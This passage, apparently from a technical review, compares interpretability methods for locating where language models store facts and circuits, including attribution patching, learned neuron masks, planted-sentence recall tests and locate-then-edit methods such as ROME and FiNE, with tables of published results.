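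In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended this comparison to four models and to arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computed the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so an area of 0 is best. They also trained a small model to do the name task with a known circuit. The last column of the table gives the area under the ROC curve for that model (higher is better). The averages in the table are over 11 combinations of model and task.

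| Method | Name task, GPT-2 | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

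Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG first on average, but its lead over plain EAP on this measure comes entirely from the name task on Qwen-2.5. Over the other ten combinations of task and model, EAP is slightly ahead (0.068 against 0.073, where lower is better). The measure gives little weight to small circuits, because circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for 90% of the area. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, and EAP-IG's advantage was clearer at that size.

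Exact patching, which the gradient methods only approximate, was best on GPT-2. Surprisingly, it was far behind on Qwen-2.5 and did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they could only run it on fewer examples, though too few examples would normally move a score towards chance, not below it. They also note that patching measures each edge's effect separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together. A gradient score can therefore agree poorly with single patches and still select a good circuit.

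### How large are the errors?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the five tests of factual recall, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 42% and 69% of the range of true effects. In the other nine tests, it was between 7% and 44%.

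The ranking of the components was often more accurate than these figures suggest. Kendall's correlation with the true ranking ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, with the highest value for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where the error was 52%. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads. The head it missed, which detects repeated words, ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution because the estimate was 4.4 times too small.

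Zhang and Wang trace the errors to how the part of the network after the patched component responds to the patch, and correct them with the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta=a'-a$ and $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ with respect to the activation. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error on GPT-2's name task from 18% to 3%. It helped much less on factual recall, where the error fell from 52% to 41% in Gemma-2-2B and from 69% to 64% in Pythia-410M.

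Integrated gradients, computed separately for each component, left nearly identical errors of 41% and 64%. By completeness, this calculation should converge on the true patching effect as the number of steps grows. The similar errors from two different methods suggest that curvature isn't the main problem, and that the estimate and the measured patch may not describe quite the same intervention. The figures for factual recall may therefore overstate the linear approximation's error.

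*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that the errors are systematic. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A component's error also tended to have the same sign from prompt to prompt, which makes it predictable but means that averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues measured exact effects on a few prompts and used them to correct average effects on new ones, which cut the error on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

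### The same prompts, two methods

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares EAP-IG with activation patching on prompts that ask Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Activation patching ranked attention layer 24 first, followed by attention layer 21 and MLP layers 35 and 31. EAP-IG also gave high scores to attention layers 19 to 24 and MLP layer 31. The paper concludes that both methods recover the same circuit.

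Gradient scores agree only roughly with direct interventions, and the agreement depends on the direction of the patch. When the researchers patched altered activations into the normal run, attention layer 24 was the most disruptive component, with an effect of about 0.56. For that direction, EAP-IG scored every attention layer close to zero and ranked MLP layer 31 as the most disruptive. On a different set of prompts, the researchers judged EAP-IG unreliable for identifying single components, and they use it to narrow the search before patching.

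### Predicting combined ablations

If the effects of single patches don't add up, one can choose scores that predict combined ablations directly. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR. They ablate a random 5% or 10% of a model's components, record its output on an example, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then use linear regression to find the scores $w_i$ that best fit

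$$f(C')\approx b+\sum_{i\notin C'}w_i$$

where $f(C')$ is the output after ablating the set $C'$. The test is how well the fitted scores predict the output for new random sets, measured by the correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

In three image classifiers, COAR predicted the effects of new ablations better than gradient times parameter, the exact effects of ablating components one at a time, and two scores based on integrated gradients. The largest test used 82,944 weight rows, the same kind of unit that Eswar and colleagues removed from language models. Shah and colleagues used 200,000 ablations for those rows, more than twice the number needed to ablate each row once.

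COAR's extra runs can detect components that back each other up, which single ablations can miss. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two components is present and 0 otherwise. Ablating one alone has no effect, so both get a single-ablation score of 0. If COAR ablates a random 10% of components, ablating one of the two changes the output only when the other is also ablated, so each gets a score of about 0.1. The nonzero scores identify both components, but they predict that ablating both lowers the output by 0.2, when the true drop is 1. The scores also depend on the share of components ablated, so they describe average effects in a slightly damaged model. A high correlation on random sets doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a set chosen to remove a particular fact.

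### Single weights as units

All these methods compare components that researchers chose in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight can have a recognisable role. They studied two small language models trained to have about 98% or 99% of their weights set to zero, and compared them with two ordinary (dense) models.

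For each sampled non-zero MLP weight, they set the weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed rules for when the weight matters, written as short computer programs. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, the researchers deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. With $\ell_0$ as the normal loss, $\ell_\varnothing$ as the loss without the weight, and $\ell_f$ as the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, they computed

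$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\ell_f-\ell_0}{\ell_\varnothing-\ell_0}$$

For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense models. The fairest comparison is between the sparse model at 9.6% and the dense model at 1.5%, because they had the same architecture and training text. Testing on new text was essential because 12% of the weights in the weaker dense model had passed on the text used to write the rules.

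Single weights can therefore be meaningful units in a model trained to make them meaningful, although most non-zero weights failed the test even in that setting. In dense models, very few weights had a large enough effect for a clear test, which may partly explain the difference. The critical weights that Datta and colleagues found in dense models have enormous effects, but they would probably fail too, because removing one makes the whole model collapse and so affects almost everything the model does.

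## Can the scores find information planted in known parameters?

Ablation and patching can test whether parameters affect a model's output, but not whether they store a given fact, because nobody knows where a pretrained model stores it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking whether a second attribution method selects the same neurons is circular, since it shows only that the two methods agree.

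Planting avoids the circularity because the experimenter decides the location before the model learns the information. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) used it to compare five methods in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*

### The injection test

The planted information came from 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The models were two versions of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, all trained on older text. Chang and colleagues repeated these steps for each sentence:

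1. Take the pretrained model and choose 1% of its value vectors at random, from all layers. (In a second version of the test, choose 0.1%.)
2. Train only those vectors on the sentence, until the loss is below 0.05. The model then typically gives each right token a probability of about 95%.
3. Score every MLP neuron for its importance to the sentence, and select the top 1% (or 0.1%) in each layer.
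4. Compute the selection's recall of the planted neurons.

Integrated gradients here scales all the neurons of a layer together from zero, in 20 steps, and averages the scores over the tokens of the sentence. "Zero-Out" removes each neuron in turn and records the rise in loss, so it measures the exact effect that other scores approximate. "Activations" multiplies a neuron's average absolute activation by the length of its value vector. Slimming and Hard Concrete are learned masks, explained below. The table gives recall in per cent.

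| Method | GPT-2 small, 1% planted | Pythia-2.8B, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 37.0 | 39.9 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 10.6 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 34.0 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Every method beats a random selection that takes the same share of each layer as the methods do, so integrated gradients carries some information about where the sentence is stored. But the sentence was planted in about 5,200 of Pythia-6.9B's 524,288 MLP neurons, and integrated gradients found about 670 of them. It selected as many neurons as were planted, so about 87% of those it selected had not been changed by the training. Selecting the top 5% of neurons instead raised recall to 27.2% for integrated gradients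 and 76.4% for Hard Concrete.

Integrated gradients seems to make errors because a neuron's effect on the sentence is a poor guide to whether it stores anything new. To produce a definition of the Gamma variant, the model also needs neurons that handle grammar and common words, and removing one of them raises the loss even though training never changed it. Removing a planted neuron deletes its whole value vector, including whatever that vector did before the planting. Poor estimates of the effects don't seem to be the cause, because Zero-Out measures them exactly and did no better on Pythia-2.8B. Using up to 300 steps instead of 20 didn't help either.

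Selecting the same share of neurons from every layer also helped the methods, since the planted neurons were spread evenly. When Chang and colleagues ranked all the neurons together, integrated gradients' recall fell from 12.8% to 8.9% on Pythia-6.9B and from 20.5% to 10.3% on GPT-2 small. All the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so they rarely selected any from the upper ones. For a fact the model learned in ordinary training, nobody would know how many neurons to select from each layer.

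### Learned masks

Slimming and Hard Concrete give each neuron a mask that multiplies its activation, where 1 leaves the neuron as it is and 0 removes it. They freeze the model and train all the masks together, to keep the loss on the sentence low with as few neurons as possible. Slimming minimises

$$\ell(m)+\lambda\sum_i|m_i|$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the loss with the masks in place and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a neuron. Every mask starts at 1, and its value after training is the neuron's score.

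Slimming tends to leave most masks somewhere between 0 and 1, which doesn't show whether the model could do without the neuron altogether. Hard Concrete draws each mask at random during training, in a way that makes exact zeros and ones common:

$$\hat m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac1\beta\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log m_i\Big)\right),\qquad \bar m_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,\hat m_i-0.1)\big)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $m_i$ is the parameter that training adjusts, and $\bar m_i$ is the mask. A low $\beta$ pushes the mask towards 0 or 1. With $m_i=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the mask is exactly 0 in 44% of draws, exactly 1 in another 44%, and somewhere between in the rest. The penalty is the probability that the mask is not zero, summed over neurons, and the final score is $m_i/(1+m_i)$.

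Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they consider many neurons at once. If either of two planted neurons is enough to produce a word, Zero-Out gives both a score of 0, but a learned mask has to keep at least one. The penalty favours dropping the other, so the mask keeps enough neurons to produce the sentence but can leave out some that store it.

The two mask methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, were also faster than integrated gradients and Zero-Out. Scoring one sequence on Pythia-6.9B took about 12 seconds with Slimming, a minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with integrated gradients and eight and a half hours with Zero-Out. But both mask methods were sensitive to their settings, which Chang and colleagues tuned on five sequences from each dataset. In the injection test, these were apparently sentences whose planted locations they knew, and no such locations are known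 for facts a model learned in ordinary training.

Another weakness is that a mask trained with one penalty selects a set of roughly one size, and may rank the neurons badly at other sizes. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested a Hard Concrete method on the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by patching all the neurons outside the selection. They measured how often the model still preferred the right answer, and averaged the results over selection sizes, giving small selections substantial weight. Over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, the Hard Concrete method averaged about 0.19 and integrated gradients about 0.60. This test measures the neurons' effect on the model's answers, not whether a method finds planted information, but it suggests that the masks' lead in the injection test may not hold in general.

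Their own method learns to rank the components instead of choosing one set. At each training step it draws a random budget $k$ and gives component $i$ the mask $\sigma(S_i+c_k)$, where $S_i$ is the component's score and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. The scores therefore have to work for every budget. All the scores start at zero, so at the first step every mask has the same value and all the components are partway between their altered and normal activations, which is a point on the path of integrated gradients. Averaged over budgets, the first update is a weighted form of integrated gradients, with the mean over components subtracted. Later updates differ from it because by then some components are mostly on and others mostly off. On the same eight tasks this method averaged 0.56, or 0.62 when small budgets were drawn more often, so it roughly matched integrated gradients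 at finding small sets. It has not yet been tested on planted facts.

### The deletion test

A method that finds planted information may still fail on text that a model memorised in ordinary training. To test this, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages that each Pythia model could continue almost word for word from the first 32 tokens, and 105 such passages for GPT2-XL, including poems, software licences and mailing addresses. For each target passage, they zeroed the top-scoring neurons in every layer except the bottom one, because zeroing neurons there damaged all memorised text alike. They then measured how much accuracy (the share of the continuation's tokens that the model predicts correctly) fell on the target and on the other passages. The table gives these drops for Pythia-6.9B in percentage points.

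| Method | Target, 0.1% removed | Others, 0.1% removed | Target, 0.5% removed | Others, 0.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When 0.5% of the neurons were removed, Hard Concrete erased the most of the target but also did the most damage elsewhere. Chang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, with integrated gradients best preserving other text. But they compare the methods at the same number of neurons, not at the same amount of forgetting. On Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete erased 29.2 points of the target and 3.8 points of the other passages. Removing 0.5% with integrated gradients erased 32.3 and 4.9 points. Integrated gradients was therefore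 no more specific than Hard Concrete on this model, and it needed five times as many neurons to erase about the same amount of the target. On Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison favours integrated gradients, which erased 2.1 points of the other passages, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

The damage to other passages followed a pattern. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address hurt recall of other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods fail to isolate the right neurons, or the model uses the same neurons for related texts and no more specific set exists. The deletion test can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can the injection test, because each of its models contains only one planted sentence.

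Chang and colleagues also compared removing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT2-XL with removing the same number from a single layer. Spreading the removals out erased more of the target, except when the single layer was the bottom one, where removing neurons again harmed everything. They conclude that memorised text is stored across many layers, but the same result would appear if later layers only passed on and amplified what a few earlier layers had retrieved.

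Both tests show the gap between learned masks and the other methods, but they don't rank all five methods in the same order, although Chang and colleagues say they do. Slimming beat Hard Concrete in several injection tests. On both Pythia models, Activations beat integrated gradients when 0.1% of the vectors were planted, but did worse than integrated gradients in the deletion test.

### Planted and natural storage

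Activations is a crude score, and its success may be a sign that planting leaves traces that natural learning would not. When only 0.1% of the value vectors have to hold a whole sentence, and training continues until the loss is almost zero, each vector may have to change a great deal. If the vectors become longer, Activations will score them higher because of their length. The table is consistent with this, since the recall of Activations on Pythia-6.9B rose from 7.9% to 34.0% when the planted set shrank to a tenth of its size. Chang and colleagues suggest instead that the information is more concentrated and so easier to find. Ranking the vectors by length alone would help to decide between these explanations.

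Boglioni and colleagues object that the injection trains the chosen weights without ordinary text to balance the new sentence. When they planted information themselves, to study unlearning, they mixed in ordinary text, and a classifier could barely tell the planted weights from the others.

Other features of the design make the test too hard. A neuron that is barely active on a sentence can contribute almost nothing to the model's output there, however its value vector is changed, but it still counts as a right answer if it was among those randomly chosen. Perfect recall may therefore be impossible. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee every planted vector is used, and give this as a reason for also planting in 0.1% of neurons.

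The random choice of locations is the hardest feature of the test to judge. Ordinary training can change every weight, including those in attention layers, and need not spread a fact evenly over the value vectors of all layers. If it concentrates facts in a few layers, a method could do better or worse on them than on planted ones, depending on whether its scores favour those layers. The test also covers only the exact wording of one sentence, which is also used to compute the scores. A method that passes might still fail to find the parameters a model uses to answer differently worded questions about a fact.

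Later work has planted circuits instead of sentences, and learned masks no longer do best on these. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers with known circuits. ACDC, which patches edges directly, recovered those circuits much better than a learned-mask method did, and about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. On the known circuit in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 for a learned mask, about the same as for plain edge attribution patching and below the best version with integrated gradients. Learned masks may offer less advantage for a circuit with a few strong connections than for a sentence spread over thousands of neurons.

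*InterpBench* presents its models as a worst-case test, on the grounds that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on large language models. Exact edge patching failed on the benchmark's planted circuit but did best on the name task in GPT-2, which casts doubt on this claim.

### SNIP and Wanda

There seems to be no published test of SNIP or Wanda against planted locations. The closest thing to a test of Wanda is the Activations score. For the matrix that turns MLP activations into outputs, whose column $j$ is the value vector $v_j$, combining a column's Wanda scores as the root of their summed squares gives

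$$\sqrt{\sum_i\big(|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2\big)^2}=\lVert v_j\rVert\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

which differs from Activations only in averaging the squares of the activations instead of their absolute values. A Wanda score for whole neurons would therefore probably get similar results, such as the 7.9% recall on Pythia-6.9B with 1% planted.

Boglioni and colleagues planted information in randomly chosen individual weights, so their models would allow a direct test of whether the scores can locate single weights. Wanda should do little better than chance at finding the planted weights. Its input norms are the same for planted and unplanted weights in a column, so it could find the planted ones only if training had made them larger. SNIP is more likely to find them because its gradients depend on the planted answer, but those gradients are close to zero once a model has memorised a text almost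 perfectly.

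## Does an edit succeed more often where the fact was located?

Researchers often judge localisation by whether it helps them change a model. "Locate-then-edit" methods find the part of the model that seems responsible for a fact and rewrite the weights there, for example so that the model answers "Cork" instead of "Dublin". A successful edit is evidence that the location is right only if edits elsewhere work less well.

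### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed the best-known of these methods. Its locating step, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is":

1. The clean run uses the normal prompt, and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embedding of "Ireland", which makes "Dublin" much less likely.
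3. The restored run uses the same noise, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run and lets the later layers continue as usual.

The tracing effect of that activation is the rise in the probability of "Dublin" from the corrupted run to the restored run.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15 of 48. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected just before the model produces its answer.

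Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any given fact equally well. If so, it shouldn't matter much which of them is edited. In any case, tracing restores activations, which include what earlier layers computed, so it shows where information about Ireland passes through the model, not which weights hold it.

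### ROME

The editing step, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one MLP layer, the matrix $W$ whose columns are the value vectors. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the vector of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's output, $Wk$.

To insert a fact, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the activations over several short texts that end with its name. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. The new matrix is

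$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the subject's own key and should be close to 0 for the keys of unrelated subjects.

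The formula doesn't depend on where the model stores the old answer, so the new answer may simply outweigh the old one. The key depends much more on the subject than on the question, so editing the model's answer about Ireland's capital can affect its answers to other questions about Ireland.

MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and can insert many facts at once.

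Researchers usually choose one layer to edit per model, based on tracing effects averaged over many facts. Some skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at an editing toolkit's default layer.

### Measuring an edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used three scores, each with a best value of 1. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of the new, false answer before and after the edit.

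- The **rewrite score** is $(p'-p)/(1-p)$ on the edited prompt, the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved.
- The **paraphrase score** applies the same formula to rewordings that keep the subject's name.
- The **neighbourhood score** is $1-|p'-p|/(0.5+|p-0.5|)$ on prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change.

Suppose an edit moves Paris to Italy. If the probability of "Italy" rises from 0.01 to 0.90 on the prompt about Paris, the rewrite score is 0.90. If it also rises from 0.01 to 0.30 on a prompt about Marseille, the neighbourhood score is 0.71.

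### Tracing and editing the same facts

The main experiment used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already predicted correctly. Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers separately, and measured the tracing effect of the MLP outputs around each layer. They restored these outputs at five neighbouring layers at once and measured the effect as the fraction of the probability lost to the noise that was recovered.

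ROME and MEMIT normally edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, but the tracing effects of many facts peaked outside that range, some in the first three layers and others around layers 16 to 20. If edits worked best where tracing locates a fact, these facts should have been harder to edit at layer 6, ROME's default.

Edits did not succeed more often where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

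ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the average score at layer 28 was close to zero. Nearly all the variation between layers therefore comes from layer 28, so the 94.7% doesn't mean that editors must choose the layer carefully. Almost every edit at the other layers scored near the maximum, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

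Paraphrase scores are a fairer test, because layer choice explained only 27.9% of their variance. Tracing effects explained just another 2.4 percentage points. On the average of the three scores, facts with stronger tracing effects scored somewhat lower at most layers.

Another possible explanation is that facts are spread so widely that an edit at any layer changes some of the parameters that store them. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with a larger tracing window, a second dataset and GPT2-XL, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

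### Changing the editing problem

Inserting a false answer may not require finding the true one, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems, some of which should depend more on the fact's location. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one MLP layer, and fine-tuning of five. The table gives the share of variance in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explained, as a range over the four methods, and the most that tracing added to that share with any method.

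| Problem | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (original) | Make a false answer likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer unlikely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
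| Fact forcing | Make the right answer likely despite noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact erasure is the most informative case, because removing a fact ought to depend on where it is, and tracing added almost nothing there. Tracing added most to fact forcing, which has little practical use but closely resembles tracing, with the same noisy input and target. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's tracing result.

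Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model's activations carry information about a fact, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change in the weights will best alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a fact although only some do, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others have added. This fits the way ROME works. But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

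They still see some value in tracing. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the layer's output there than at other tokens.

The study tests only causal tracing and the zeroing of MLP outputs, not integrated gradients, SNIP or Wanda, although it is sometimes cited as evidence against localisation in general. It also compares whole layers, so it can't show whether choosing particular neurons or weights within a layer would help. Neither tracing nor a successful edit establishes where a fact is stored, so the study doesn't show that facts can be edited in places other than where they are stored, although Hase and colleagues describe it that way.

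### Selected and random attention heads

Wang and Veitch's single-head edits showed that an edit can succeed at more than one location. Before those edits, they ran a larger experiment on sets of 16 heads in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers using only that head's output. They then compared the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate with 16 random sets of the same size.

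The first experiment used a standard edit, which adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The vector points from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average on truthful ones. Editing the selected heads gave much better results than editing random ones, as measured by how truthful and informative the model's answers were (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

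Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edits at the selected heads worked about as well as training across the whole model. But edits at the random heads often worked just as well, including at sets that had failed before.

The selected heads' earlier advantage therefore came largely from the kind of edit. Both the selection and the standard edit relied on the difference between a head's outputs on truthful and untruthful answers. When those outputs hardly differed, the classifier was inaccurate and the edit vector was mostly noise. A random control can be misleading if the intervention suits the selected units better than the random ones.

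The trained edits were not completely local, however. At each layer they added

$$\langle a,o\rangle\,Wb$$

to the residual stream, where $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads and $W$ is the matrix that carries them to the stream. The vector $b$ was zero except at the chosen heads, but $a$ had no such restriction. An edit that wrote through a random head could therefore use information about truthfulness from any other head in the same layer. This weakens the claim that the random heads alone were enough, though not the conclusion that a successful edit through a head fails to locate the behaviour there.

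The selected heads kept a slight advantage in multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. These heads may have a special connection to those probabilities without being a better place to change what the model writes.

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), attempts to install a new behaviour succeeded for 10% of single attention channels and 32% of single MLP units. Attention edits worked when they also changed which tokens the head attended to. The paper concludes that MLP layers are a reasonable but not a necessary default for editing.

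### Agreement on average

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that tracing can be a very good guide to where to edit, at least in one model. Masked diffusion models start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Park and Jo traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, then measured how often MEMIT edits succeeded in each group of four neighbouring layers.

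In LLaDA, the rank correlation between average tracing effect and editing success across these groups was 0.98. In Dream it was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where tracing effects had fallen.

Even the 0.98 is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Park and Jo averaged the tracing effects and the editing results over facts before comparing them, and the facts came from different datasets, so they couldn't compare the two for individual facts. A made-up example shows how such averages can agree when individual facts do not:

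| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Edit success, either fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Ranking the layers by average tracing effect gives the same order as ranking them by edit success, so the rank correlation is 1. But for fact B, the tracing effect is largest in the early layer, while an edit works best in the middle one. Within each layer, A and B have different tracing effects but the same edit success. Hase and colleagues compared facts within each layer, so they could detect only whether tracing effect and edit success vary together across facts in the same layer. The average tracing effect can suggest a good default layer even when an individual fact's tracing result doesn't help find a better one.

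The rank correlation of 0.98 is also less surprising than it looks, because neighbouring groups share three of their four layers. This overlap makes both curves smooth, and two smooth curves that decline towards the later layers will have a high rank correlation.

Park and Jo also computed a gradient score by multiplying each MLP output by its gradient, which amounts to integrated gradients with a single step. Averaged over facts, these scores had a rank correlation with tracing effects of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Choosing layers by gradient score would therefore have given much the same layers as tracing, and would have been a similarly poor guide to editing Dream. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found integrated gradients less informative than tracing in GPT models.

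The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the strongest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the subject's last token.

### Choosing neurons

After a ROME edit changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to "cello teacher" in LLaMA-2, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, attribute such side effects to imprecise localisation. Their method, FiNE, edits a few neurons instead of a whole matrix.

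FiNE scores neuron $i$ for an answer token $t$ by

$$c_i=m_i\,(u_t\cdot v_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, $v_i$ is its value vector, and $u_t$ holds the weights that turn the final residual stream into a score for token $t$. Like Yu and Ananiadou's score, this counts only the neuron's direct contribution to the answer. FiNE selects the top five neurons for each answer token, leaving out the model's last three layers, and trains a vector to add to each neuron's value vector. In LLaMA-2 it changes about 97,000 weights per fact, compared with about 45 million for ROME.

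Pan and colleagues also tested FiNE with random neurons and ROME without its localisation step, apparently editing random layers instead. The table shows, as percentages, how often the edit succeeded, how often the model answered correctly when a prompt used another name for the subject, and how often other facts about the subject stayed the same.

| Model | Method | Edit succeeded | Other name | Other facts kept |
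|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | ROME, no localisation | 96.8 | 70.2 | 62.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| LLaMA-2 | FiNE, random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| LLaMA-3 | ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| LLaMA-3 | ROME, no localisation | 96.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 |
| LLaMA-3 | FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| LLaMA-3 | FiNE, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

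FiNE does far less damage than ROME to other facts about the subject, but little of this advantage comes from finding the right neurons. When FiNE edited random neurons instead of the ones it had located, it kept 40.3 points of its 43.5-point lead over ROME on LLaMA-2, and 42.2 of 48.6 on LLaMA-3. Most of the improvement seems to come from changing only a few neurons, or from the way FiNE trains the change.

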